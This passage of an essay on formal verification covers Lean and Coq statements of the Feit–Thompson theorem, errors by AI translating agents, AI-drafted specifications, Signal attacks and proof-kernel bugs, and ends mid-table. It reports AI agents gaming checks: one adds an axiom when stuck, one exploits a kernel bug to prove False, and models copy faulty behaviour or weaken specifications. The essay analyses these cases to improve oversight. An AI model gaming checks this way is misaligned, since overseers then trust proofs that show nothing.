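The fourth premise is that somebody can state the property they want proved, which is where mathematics and real systems differ most. An AI can keep guessing at a proof because the proof kernel rejects wrong guesses, but no kernel can check whether the theorem states the property they wanted.

### The theorem in one line

Reservoir gives the statement that Ishida's agents proved in Lean. With one name shortened, it reads:

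`theorem feitThompson {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G] (h1 : Odd (Nat.card G)) : IsSolvable G`

`G` is a type, here a collection of elements, and the star means it can be at any of the levels into which Lean sorts its types. `[Group G]` gives the collection an operation that obeys the group axioms, and `[Finite G]` is the assumption that it has finitely many elements. The curly and square brackets mark what Lean fills in automatically when someone uses the theorem. `Nat.card G` is the number of elements, and `h1` names the assumption that this number is odd. The claim after the last colon is that `G` is solvable.

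A careful reader also has to look up the definitions, some of which are slightly surprising. For example, `Nat.card` returns 0 for an infinite collection, because functions in Lean, like those in Coq, must always return something. Since 0 is even, the assumption of odd order already excludes infinite groups, and `[Finite G]` is redundant. A theorem about groups of even order would need `[Finite G]`, because without it the theorem would also apply to every infinite group.

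Mathlib's definition of `IsSolvable` starts with the subgroup of G generated by all products of the form aba⁻¹b⁻¹, then repeats the construction inside that subgroup, and so on. G is solvable if this reaches the identity alone after finitely many steps. In the group of 21 maps, the first step gives the seven shifts. Shifts commute with each other, so the second step leaves only the identity. Algebra textbooks prove that this definition is equivalent to the one that uses chains of subgroups with abelian quotients.

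Rocq's *coq-mathcomp-odd-order* (2025), the page for the Coq proof, gives that team's version:

`forall (gT : finGroupType) (G : {group gT}), odd #|G| -> solvable G`

Here gT is the large ambient group described earlier, G is a group inside it, `#|G|` is the number of elements of G, and the arrow means "implies". The line is short because it relies on many definitions in the library. A sceptic might not want to study the library, so the team restated the theorem in Coq's bare logic.

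The bare version is about any collection T with a multiplication, an identity and an inverse, called mul, one and inv. G picks out some of the elements of T, and n is a natural number. The theorem makes four assumptions and draws one conclusion:

| Part of the statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `group_axioms T mul one inv` | Assumption: the operations obey the group axioms |
| `group T mul one inv G` | Assumption: G is a group under these operations |
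| `finite_of_order T G n` | Assumption: G has n elements |
| `odd n` | Assumption: n is odd |
| `solvable_group T mul one inv G` | Conclusion: G is solvable |

According to Nie and colleagues, the file containing this version is self-contained and uses no special notation. The file also derives the bare statement from the library's version, and Coq's proof kernel checks that derivation.

For Lean, an outsider, Kim Morrison, wrote the statement as a problem for lean-eval, using only definitions already in Mathlib. Morrison's line is the same as Ishida's except for two names. A submission with matching text could still prove something trivial if it contained its own definition of `IsSolvable` that every group satisfies, so lean-eval checks submissions with a program called Comparator. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the program builds the trusted statement and the submitted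 solution separately. It checks that every definition the statement relies on is the same in both and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then runs the submitted proof through the proof kernel again.

Comparator takes Morrison's line as given, so a person still has to decide whether that line matches the theorem Feit and Thompson proved. Anyone who has taken a course in group theory can do this in minutes, because mathematicians settled the meaning of "group", "odd" and "solvable" long ago.

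The check is weaker when the solver has to fill in part of the statement. Suppose the challenge is to answer true or false and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to that answer. A solver can instead fill in the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation says that someone or something else must always check such solutions.

Some theorems are much harder to audit. FormaTheoria also proved the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which identifies the finite simple groups with a "strongly embedded" subgroup as exactly those in three families of matrix groups. The definition of a strongly embedded subgroup takes three lines of Lean, and a reader can compare it with a textbook. But two of the families were not in Mathlib, and one has an elaborate construction that few readers would check. The project therefore includes a proof that every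 group in the three families has a strongly embedded subgroup, although the classification does not require this proof. If someone had constructed the wrong groups, the proof would probably have failed.

### Mistakes in translating a textbook

FormaTheoria's translating agent made mistakes even when working from published mathematics. Nie and colleagues distinguish mistranslated theorems that cannot be proved from those that cannot be used.

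One result in Peterfalvi's book concerns a subgroup S chosen nine pages earlier. The agent's first translation left out the properties S has because of that choice. The result was unprovable without them, so the proof got stuck. Another agent then compared the two passages and restored the missing properties.

In another result, the agent put the conclusions among the assumptions, so the translated theorem had the form "if A and B, then B". Lean accepted a trivial proof of it. The mistake became apparent only when a later proof required the theorem, which could not be applied without first proving B.

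The system's review agent looks for such mistakes with a checklist that covers conclusions stated as assumptions, missing conditions, confusion between "for some" and "for all", and library definitions that differ subtly from the book's. The main part of Peterfalvi's book has fourteen sections, and the review agent sent eleven of them back at least once.

To measure how much review helps, Nie and colleagues picked ten definitions and theorems at random from their sources, had them translated under four conditions, and judged the results by hand.

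| Review | Correct translations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 23 million |
| Accept or reject only | 7 of 10 | 36 million |
| Accept or reject, with reasons | 9 of 10 | 64 million |
| The same, with a checklist improved from earlier failures | 10 of 10 | 60 million |

Ten items are too few to tell how large the effect is. The improved checklist was also based on failures in the same project, so it might work less well on other books. But four wrong translations out of ten is a lot for textbook mathematics, where nearly every term has an accepted definition.

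Later proofs that use a theorem also test whether it was stated correctly, as they did for the theorem that assumed its own conclusion. Software proofs have the same safeguard for intermediate results, such as the specifications of single functions in xv6. But no later proof uses a project's main theorem, so only people can notice a mistake in its statement. For Feit–Thompson, they can check the statement by reading one line and a few definitions.

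### Files that the assistant must not delete

Requirements for software usually start out in ordinary language. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that can edit people's documents, and wants to prove the following:

The assistant must not delete a user's files unless the user has agreed.

To formalise this, we can describe a run of the program as a sequence of events e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. Let delete(u, f) be the event that the assistant deletes file f, which belongs to user u, and let agree(u, f) be the event that u agrees to this. The obvious formal version is that, for every u, f and j:

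eⱼ = delete(u, f) ⇒ there is an i < j such that eᵢ = agree(u, f)

In words, every deletion comes after an agreement for the same user and file. This is a safety property in the technical sense, because any violation happens at a particular deletion.

An assistant might never delete anything but sometimes save an empty document over a file. All its runs would satisfy the formula because they contain no delete events, even though the user would lose the work in that file.

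Another assistant asks on Monday whether it may delete `notes.txt`. The user agrees, and the assistant deletes the file. On Tuesday the user writes new notes under the same name, and the assistant deletes them without asking. Monday's agreement came before Tuesday's deletion, so this run satisfies the formula too. A proof kernel would accept a correct proof that either program meets the specification.

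We can repair the formula by looking at what the user loses. Let lose(u, f, c) be the event that the assistant does something to file f after which its old contents, c, are no longer in any of u's files. An agreement should also name the contents, work only once, and be open to withdrawal. The new formula is:

eⱼ = lose(u, f, c) ⇒ there is an i < j such that eᵢ = agree(u, f, c), and no event between them is lose(u, f, c) or withdraw(u, f, c)

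The table compares the two formulas with what the user would want.

| What the assistant does | First formula | Repaired formula | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves an empty document over a file without asking | allows it | forbids it | would object |
| Deletes Tuesday's notes on Monday's agreement | allows it | forbids it | would object |
| Moves a file, without asking, to a folder where the user will never find it | allows it | allows it | would object |
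| Corrects a spelling mistake on request, without asking whether it may discard the old version | allows it | forbids it | would be happy |

The repaired formula is still too weak in one case and is now too strong in another. The company could solve the spelling problem by having the assistant keep every old version, but then deleting a file would no longer get rid of it, which is bad for a user who wants a private letter gone.

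The hardest question is what counts as agreement. The formula treats agree(u, f, c) as an event that happens, but some part of the system has to decide when to record it. If that part is the assistant, it can satisfy the formula by recording an agreement before every deletion, whether or not the user agreed. Even a program designed to record only real agreements faces hard cases. A user who says "clear out my old downloads" may or may not mean the tax return that has been there since March. Another user may be typing and press Enter just as the question appears. If two people share a folder, it is unclear whose agreement the assistant needs.

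Donaldson quotes Hall's claim, in "Seven Myths of Formal Methods", that "the mathematics for specification is easy" and that any practising engineer should know it. Donaldson has found writing specifications harder than Hall suggests. The file example partly supports both views. Its logic needs little more than "for every", "there is" and "before", but choosing the events is difficult, and knowing more mathematics would not help much.

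### What the analyses of Signal left out

A specification can also fail because it covers too little of the system. Researchers have heavily analysed the security of the messaging app Signal, but *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) describes two ways for a malicious server to insert messages into people's conversations. Each attack uses a poorly documented feature that earlier formal analyses had missed.

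One of these features is usernames, which Signal introduced in early 2022. It had previously identified people by phone number, so the app now had to connect the two kinds of identity. Its method let the server insert messages into one-to-one conversations in some circumstances. Users would see a warning that their safety number had changed. Two people can compare this code to make sure that nobody is impersonating either of them, but in this case the numbers would match.

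The other feature, sealed sender, hides who sent a message. The Android app skipped some necessary key checks and lost context when different components handled parts of the cryptography. A malicious server could use these errors to insert messages into any conversation, including group chats, at any time without users being able to tell. The flaw had probably been there since 2018. Signal fixed the username problem two days after Truong and colleagues reported it, and the sealed sender problem after eight days.

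These attacks do not refute theorems about the parts of Signal that the analyses covered. A theorem about key exchange can be true and useful without covering usernames. But people who hear that Signal has been formally analysed may assume this means the whole app. De Moura's Signal Shot project will also have to decide what to include. The sealed sender errors were also in the code, so a proof about the design alone might have missed them even if it had covered the feature.

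Sometimes the statement to be proved leaves out a property that everyone took for granted. The University of Vienna's *Paper accepted at the 35th USENIX Security Symposium* describes work by Gegenhuber and colleagues on group chats in WhatsApp, Signal, iMessage and Threema. They found that a group member can make different recipients see different content without breaking the encryption. End-to-end encryption concerns who can read a message, but people in a group chat also assume that they are all reading the same one.

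### Whether a requirement can be formalised completely

Some people conclude from cases like these that no formal specification can fully capture a requirement written in ordinary language. The argument can be stated as four premises.

1. A formal specification judges a run only by what the model records, such as events and the contents of files.

2. Two situations can look identical in the model although the requirement permits one and forbids the other.

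3. Any specification that uses this model must then get at least one of the two wrong.

4. Adding detail to the model never gets rid of all such pairs.

The first premise is true by definition, and the third follows from it, because a formula has the same truth value for two identical sequences of events. The file example illustrates the second premise. One user reads the question and clicks "yes", while another clicks "yes" by accident, and both runs contain the same agree event. We could extend the model to include how long the question was on the screen. That would distinguish some accidental clicks from some deliberate ones, but a third user might look at the question for a full minute and misunderstand it.

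The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, which is false for some requirements. For the zlib equation and for sorting a list, only the data matters, and the model contains all of it. The premise is much more plausible for words like "agree", "harm" or "mislead", because whether they apply depends on what people understood and wanted, which a program can observe only indirectly. Nobody could prove the premise for such words without first defining them formally. People also disagree about what some requirements mean. In those cases there is no right answer for a specification to match, so whoever writes it is making a policy decision.

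We think the argument succeeds for many of the requirements people care about most. But it is a weaker objection to formal verification than it may seem, because a partial specification can still exclude a whole class of faults. The repaired formula does not define agreement, but a program proved to satisfy it will never lose Tuesday's notes because of Monday's agreement, in any run, including runs no tester thought of. Similarly, seL4's integrity property does not define harm, but it rules out every unauthorised change to data within its model.

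People can also extend a specification once they know what it lacks. In a new formal analysis of Signal, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) found attacks on forward secrecy, the property that someone who steals current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. To their knowledge, these were the first such attacks on Signal. Its developers fixed the problems, and the analysis also gave new guarantees. So although a formal analysis can leave something out, another can find the omission, provided that someone thinks to look in the right place.

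Another reply is that we can test specifications, much as we test programs. Each row of the table about files tests whether the formula gives the verdict we know is right. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this for short programming tasks. One task is to sort the entries in every third position of a list, starting with the first, and leave the others alone. For the input 5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2, the right output is 2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5. A specification should accept that output and reject the unchanged list. One that omits the requirement that the chosen entries be in order would accept both, and the test would expose the mistake. Yang and colleagues get wrong outputs by making small changes to a correct program and running it.

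Tests cover only the cases that a person or program has come up with. Sorting tasks come with a correct program that generates test cases, but for the file assistant, people would have to think of the hidden folder themselves.

So people can state the property they want for parts of a large system whose job has a mathematical description, such as compressing data or keeping one program out of another's memory. For a requirement like the one about files, people can prove something useful, but only after they have made a number of decisions, which they would still have to make even if proofs took less work and libraries were better.

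### Specifications written by AI

AI can also draft specifications, which leaves people to read and correct them. Recent measurements suggest that the drafts need careful reading, although most of those measurements understate what AI can do.

Yang and colleagues gave six models an English description and a correct program for each of 164 programming tasks, and asked them to write specifications in Rocq. A specification passed if the model could prove that it accepted every correct output, an average of 756 per task, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 tasks, or 28%. This low score reflects weak proving at least as much as bad specifications. Experts had also written and cross-checked a specification for each task, and the same model could prove that these accepted all the correct outputs for only 50 tasks. Even the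 newest of the six models date from late 2025.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, had AI systems write specifications and proofs for 762 tasks in the programming language Rust, and checked the results with Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs mostly automatically. Only 42.3% of the results that Verus accepted also passed checks that the specification was not trivial, gave the right verdict on known inputs and outputs, and was provably equivalent to a reference specification.

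One program that Verus accepted correctly returns the shortest list in a collection. Its specification says that the result must be as short as the shortest list, but not that it must come from the collection. If the collection contains the lists [1, 2] and [3], the specification also allows [9], so proving that a program meets this specification does not show that the program is correct.

The figure of 42.3% is probably too low, because Verus can fail to prove that two specifications are equivalent when they are. The team also picked out 61 suspicious references and judged that 36 probably had defects. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version. But tests alone missed a lot. Of the accepted results that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

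In both studies the program was meant to be correct, but people verify programs because they don't know whether they are correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested three models on 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave the models each program and the English requirement it did not meet, without mentioning the fault. A faithful specification should make verification of such a program fail. Each model produced a well-formed and faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs.

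In most of the other cases, verification failed for some other reason, which is a nuisance but does not mislead anyone. The dangerous outcome, in which a faulty program passes, happened for 4% of the programs with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, and for 8% and 9% with the others. In some of these cases the specification was too weak to exclude the fault. More often, the model had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification, as FM-Agent's model did with the C compiler.

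Copying a program's formula into its specification is tempting because it makes the proof easy, as a correct program from the same study shows. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows at each step by all the cells that share a side with it. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a specification with this same formula, and the verification tool proved it at once. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it wrote a specification that described how the diamond grows. This is closer to the requirement, but proving that it leads to the formula requires induction, and the tool could not find such a proof. If the program had contained a plus sign instead of the minus sign, the copied specification would have been wrong too, and the tool would still have proved that the program met it.

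The figure of a quarter is also probably too low. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and the automatic method for judging specifications left many of GPT-5.5's unclassified. In a sample of 50 of them, people judged 15 faithful, while the automatic method found 7. But switching on reasoning would not remove the basic problem, which is that a verifier is given only the program, the specification and the proof, and not the requirement in English. For it to compare the specification with the requirement, somebody would have to write the requirement in a formal language and then check that version against the English.

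This matters most when one AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, because weakening the specification is often the easiest way to get a proof accepted. The solvers were not allowed to edit Morrison's statement of the Feit–Thompson theorem, so they could not weaken it. A software team could likewise approve its main specification before any agent starts on the proof.

Hiding the program from an AI while it drafts the specification might also help. But when the models in the study saw only the requirement and the function's inputs and outputs, the share of specifications that passed verification on correct programs fell from 18% to 9%, because the proof also needs facts about how the program's loops work. A compromise, in which the model first worked out from the requirement alone what the program should do and only then looked at the code, made almost no difference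 on the faulty programs. Adding rounds of feedback from the verifier and an AI judge raised the share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%.

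## What a software proof assumes, and what happens when the software changes

The fifth premise is that the proof applies to the system that runs. A proof is about a mathematical description of a program, but the program runs on a physical machine, and programmers keep changing the program after it has been proved correct.

### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody could verify a program, even in theory. His *Program verification* treats an algorithm as a logical structure, which people can reason about by deduction, and a program as something that causes a physical machine to act.

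1. Program verification aims to guarantee how a program will perform.

2. A program performs only when a physical machine runs it.

3. People know how a physical machine will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.

4. So no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed the angry debate that followed. The third step is hard to deny, since a memory chip can fail while running a correct program. Most of the dispute was about the first step. Barwise quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that people could in principle use a program's text to deduce every consequence of running it. If verification is supposed to establish that much, Fetzer is right that it cannot. But a group of verification researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that he had misrepresented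 their goal as an absolute guarantee. Others wrote that they wanted highly accurate predictions, as in any physical science.

Barwise replies that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand proves something about equations, and the result is true of the bridge only as far as the equations describe it. Barwise thinks computers are a better case than most, because people build them and know how they work. But he concedes that Fetzer's opponents often blurred the difference between a model and the thing it describes.

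We accept Fetzer's conclusion, but it has little practical use. It applies equally to a bridge, a verified program and an untested program, so it doesn't help us judge whether a proof makes failure less likely. That depends on what the proof assumes and how often those assumptions are false. Paulson (2025), who created Isabelle, adds in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that the argument works only against someone who would stop all testing of verified software. seL4's developers still test the code that they assumed to be correct in their proof, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what people intended.

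### The code around the verified part

The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. It includes the specification, whose mistakes no proof kernel can detect, and usually some unverified code.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and its protocol keeps them consistent when messages arrive late or a computer crashes. The team read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

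| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code that connects the verified part to clients, the network and the disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of Chapar's bugs shows how a true theorem can fail to protect users. Chapar stores values under names, called keys, and its proof guarantees that any client that can see an effect can also see its cause. Chapar's protocol relied on every message arriving exactly once, but the connecting code sent messages by UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate them. For example, client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first message again, and a server stores "NA" again. Client C reads "Reply" but finds "NA" where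 the request should be.

In Verdi, the connecting code did not handle line breaks inside a client's request. A client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second command, and the server would carry out both. It then sent two answers where the client expected one, so every later answer was one behind, and a request for one key could return the value of another.

Two faults in IronFleet's tools could make them report an incorrect program as verified. Its specification also allowed a server to carry out a request twice if the network duplicated it.

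The team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. They did find many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature distributed systems without proofs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the team mostly studied source code, so they could have missed faults in other parts of the trusted base. Even so, the pattern is encouraging, because the code and specifications at the edge of the verified part usually come to a few hundred lines, which people can test intensively. A testing tool the team built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

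### Compilers and runtimes

A proof about source code applies to the machine code only if the compiler translates the source correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this assumption with Csmith, which writes random C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

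CompCert, the verified compiler, did much better. Paulson notes that bugs turned up in its unverified parts, but *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the Csmith team's finding that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs found in every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong code. This is the best evidence that proof reduces failures in practice, because the team used the same method to test verified and unverified programs that do the same job.

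Csmith was still useful to CompCert's developers. When CompCert 2.0 added 64-bit integers, Csmith found several cases they had missed in which the compiler stopped with an internal error, according to a comment from the CompCert side on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These errors do not contradict CompCert's theorem, which concerns the code the compiler produces, because in these cases it produced none.

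Teams can also remove the compiler from the trusted base. Klein and colleagues originally assumed that seL4's compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker on some processors, so nobody has to trust either. The xv6 proof doesn't depend on the compiler because it applies directly to the machine instructions.

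Most programs also need a runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and other basic tasks while they run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing a program with proofs in Lean. With a lot of help from Claude, the tester ran the program 105 million times on generated inputs. The tester found no memory errors in the C code that Lean generated from it, but found two bugs outside what the proofs cover, one of them in Lean's runtime.

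### Hardware and time

A proof about machine code needs a model of the processor, and that model can be wrong. The xv6 team found a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates it into Lean. Their theorem also assumes that a core's writes to memory become visible to the other cores in the order it made them. The theorem would not apply to a processor that reorders writes.

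A model can also leave things out, such as the TLB, a small store where a processor keeps recent translations of memory addresses so that it does not have to look them up again. When an operating system gives a block of memory to a different program, it has to clear the old translation. If it doesn't, the first program can keep reading and writing memory that now belongs to the second. A proof whose model has no TLB cannot detect this mistake. seL4's list of assumptions still includes correct handling of the TLB, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on a formal model of the TLB.

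Time is the hardest omission to fix. seL4's proof of confidentiality covers every place in the kernel where one program could store information for another to read, but it doesn't cover differences in speed. For example, one program might use a secret to decide which memory to read. This pushes some of a second program's data out of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both share. The second program times its own reads, finds that some have become slower, and learns something about the secret. The theorem remains true despite this leak because the proof's model does not represent time.

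Better proofs alone cannot close this gap. Sison (2026) explains that the kernel would have to clear everything the two programs share inside the processor each time it switches between them. Earlier tests of x86 and Arm processors found that none had instructions to clear all of this state. Some of the processor features that held the remaining state could not be switched off either, so some leaks were impossible to stop. Sison and colleagues are adding protection against timing leaks to seL4's proofs, but the result will hold only on hardware that has the necessary instructions.

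### When someone breaks the cryptography

People who verify a secure system usually assume that nobody can break its encryption, as Paulson points out. Such an assumption failed for HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was meant to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that a Claude model found while working with one researcher. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

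The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴ steps. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

Suppose a team had proved in June that a program implements HAWK exactly. In August, with the program, the machine and the proof unchanged, the theorem would still have been true, and any proof kernel would still have accepted it. The program would have computed the same signatures, but they would have protected people much less well.

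Verifiers have to assume that a signature scheme has no efficient attack, because no one can yet prove it. Such a proof would also prove that P ≠ NP, an open conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. The best verifiers can do is state the assumption openly and make the scheme easy to replace.

### Bugs in the proof kernel

Every machine-checked proof depends on a proof kernel, and Lean's needed several bug fixes in 2026. *Lean4Lean*, a paper about verifying a Lean checker in Lean itself, notes that nobody reported such a bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers added features to make the kernel faster, such as built-in arithmetic on very large numbers, and these introduced some bugs.

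One bug came from an attempt to save time. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. The kernel stored the equalities it had confirmed and combined them. If it had confirmed that a equals b and that b equals c, it took a to equal c without running the test.

This made the kernel's result for a and c depend on whether it had already compared each of them with b. The change looks harmless because if a equals b and b equals c, then a does equal c. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug after using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two inputs that exploited the bug to make the kernel accept inconsistent rules for a data type, and "False" followed from those rules.

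The same release fixed bugs in software that the kernel depends on. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make a counter in Lean's runtime overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Lean also relied on an old version of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, that gave wrong results in rare cases.

Independent checkers catch many of these problems. nanoda rejected both of the OpenAI agent's inputs, and it was unaffected by the counter because it does not use Lean's runtime. But nanoda accepted a different false proof, which exploited a mistake in both kernels. Lean's developers believe the checker described in *Lean4Lean* would have rejected that proof.

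Comparator, the program that checks submissions against a trusted statement, is not enough by itself. It blocks some attacks, including one that uses a bug Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was fixed in Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). But according to the notes for version 4.33.0, other bugs get past Comparator unless people also run an external checker. After the false Collatz proof, Lean FRO promised to invest in more independent checkers. A public benchmark for them had already opened in April 2026, according to Lean FRO's *About*.

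Proof writers can also enlarge the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a fake proof that uses `native_decide`, an option that lets Lean settle a question by running compiled code. The proof then also relies on the compiler. Lean records this extra assumption as an axiom, so anyone who lists the proof's axioms will see it.

People had to work hard to construct these false proofs, and an honest mathematician is very unlikely to write one by accident. AI agents are a greater concern because they keep trying until the checker accepts something, and one of the xv6 agents added an axiom when it got stuck. AI also helps developers find kernel bugs before anyone misuses them. We think the remaining risk is small for a proof that several independent checkers accept, and much smaller than the risk from connecting code or a wrong specification.

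### What the Feit–Thompson proof has to assume

The proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem shares some of these assumptions. It relies on Coq's proof kernel, the compiler that built Coq, the computer that ran the check, and a faithful statement of the theorem. Because the theorem is about mathematical groups rather than running software, the proof does not need a model of a processor or a network, assumptions about timing or cryptography, or unverified code to connect it to a client.

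The assumptions that the Feit–Thompson proof does share with software proofs are also easier to test. Anyone can run the check again on a different computer. The theorem has had proofs in both Coq and Lean since July 2026, so a kernel bug would cast doubt on it only if both proof assistants had one that affected the proof. Few verified programs have a second proof in another system, though xv6 now does. Mathematicians had also accepted the theorem based on the 1963 proof, long before any computer checked it.

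### The argument from change

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it, and use the result elsewhere. They argued that nobody would do that for a long and tedious proof about a program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that no verifier would ever print that message for a real program.

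*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* gives an example with about 67 lines of proof for each line of code, a ratio clearly meant to sound absurd. The proof for xv6 has 240 lines for each line of code, and Rocq accepted it without its developers having to read it. Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, writing that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them. The blog of Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the paper, later carried the Csmith team's praise of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof.

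Their argument about change has held up better. A sorting algorithm does the same job for decades, and a researcher might spend two or three years on a proof if the program stayed the same. But the requirements for a real system change daily or even hourly, and altering a single line may break a program in ways nobody predicted. They concluded that a proof might not hold for a program that differs by even one line, and that there was "no reason to believe" that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original.

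seL4 provides a test. Its developers added reply capabilities, a new kind of permission, to the kernel after they had begun proving it correct. Donaldson cites their report that verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. That is about an eleventh of the work specific to seL4 in the original proof. The 1979 paper was therefore wrong that a modified program might be as hard to verify as a new one. But a person-year is a high price for one feature, and eleven such features would have cost as much as the original proof.

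The xv6 proof shows that removing an assumption can make a proof more sensitive to change. A newer version of the compiler could produce different instructions from the same source code, and the theorem would not cover them until someone repaired the proof. A team that proves its source code correct and uses a verified compiler avoids this problem, but has to trust the link between the two proofs.

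### Proofs that break after small edits

Amazon has had trouble with much smaller changes. Some of its teams use Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications and hints alongside the code and an automatic solver looks for the proof. Donaldson reports that in Amazon's production projects, verified code sometimes stopped passing verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits. Engineers working on a verified access-control program found that this problem got worse as their code grew, until it delayed releases.

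The cause lies in how solvers use general facts. Suppose a solver knows that

`decompress(compress(x)) = x`

for every x. It also knows that compress(a) = compress(b), and has to prove that a = b. A person would decompress both sides. But a solver cannot try every fact on every expression, so it waits for a pattern. If its pattern is `decompress(compress(…))`, it will not use the fact here, because "decompress" appears nowhere in the problem. If another line happens to mention decompress(compress(a)) and decompress(compress(b)), the proof succeeds. When somebody deletes that line for an unrelated reason, the proof fails, although the claim is as true as before. Donaldson notes that merely renaming variables or reordering statements can have the same effect.

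Proofs in Coq, Lean or Isabelle are less exposed to this, because they usually record which facts to use. But they also need maintenance, even in pure mathematics. The Feit–Thompson theorem has not changed since 1963, but its Coq proof has needed new releases as Coq and its libraries changed. Rocq lists version 2.3.0 of the proof, from November 2025, which works only with character theory library versions from 2.5.0 up to, but not including, 2.6. *Empirical Study of Compatibility Issues in Isabelle* examines 12,079 compatibility problems in the Archive of Formal Proofs.

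A mathematician can ignore these updates, because the 2012 proof can still be checked with the 2012 software. A company has to deal with updates to its programs, because a proof about last year's version, though still valid, doesn't cover the version customers are using now.

### Repair by AI

AI reduces the time needed to repair a proof, though the evidence for how much is mostly indirect. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) comes closest to a measurement. In it, a developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, describes using Claude to write a 7,800-line correctness proof in about 96 hours with very little human help. A comparable proof had taken the same person several months by hand. This was a new proof, not a repair, but it suggests an upper limit on repair time. If a team can redo a proof of this size in four days, it matters less whether the old one can be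 reused.

Moving a proof to a new system is more like repairing it than redesigning it. Lean's users took about two years, from May 2021 to July 2023, to move Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4. By October 2026 the xv6 team had made a larger change, moving their entire proof from Rocq to Lean. Claude also updated the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean. In all three cases the theorems stayed the same, so nobody had to redesign anything.

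A new feature is harder because it changes the invariants and specifications as well as the proofs, and changing specifications was already the slowest part of the xv6 project. If adding a feature to xv6 required the same share of the original effort as adding reply capabilities to seL4 did, it would take about nine days. That is only a rough guess, but nine days would be fast enough for a program with a new release every month and too slow for one that changes every day.

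Even if an agent can repair the proof quickly, people still have to decide what the changed program should do. If requirements change as often as De Millo and colleagues observed, people may have to revise and check the main theorem every day.

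## Which claims about AI software can be proved

An AI product contains several kinds of software, and people can state the purpose of some much more exactly than others. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, cryptography protects the message on its way, an operating system keeps it apart from other customers' data, and a server runs the model. The model is a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers, called parameters or weights, come from training. If the chatbot can send email or control machinery, its actions affect the world outside the computer. The table gives one provable claim about each kind of software.

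| Software | A claim that people could prove | How well the claim captures the goal |
|---|---|---|
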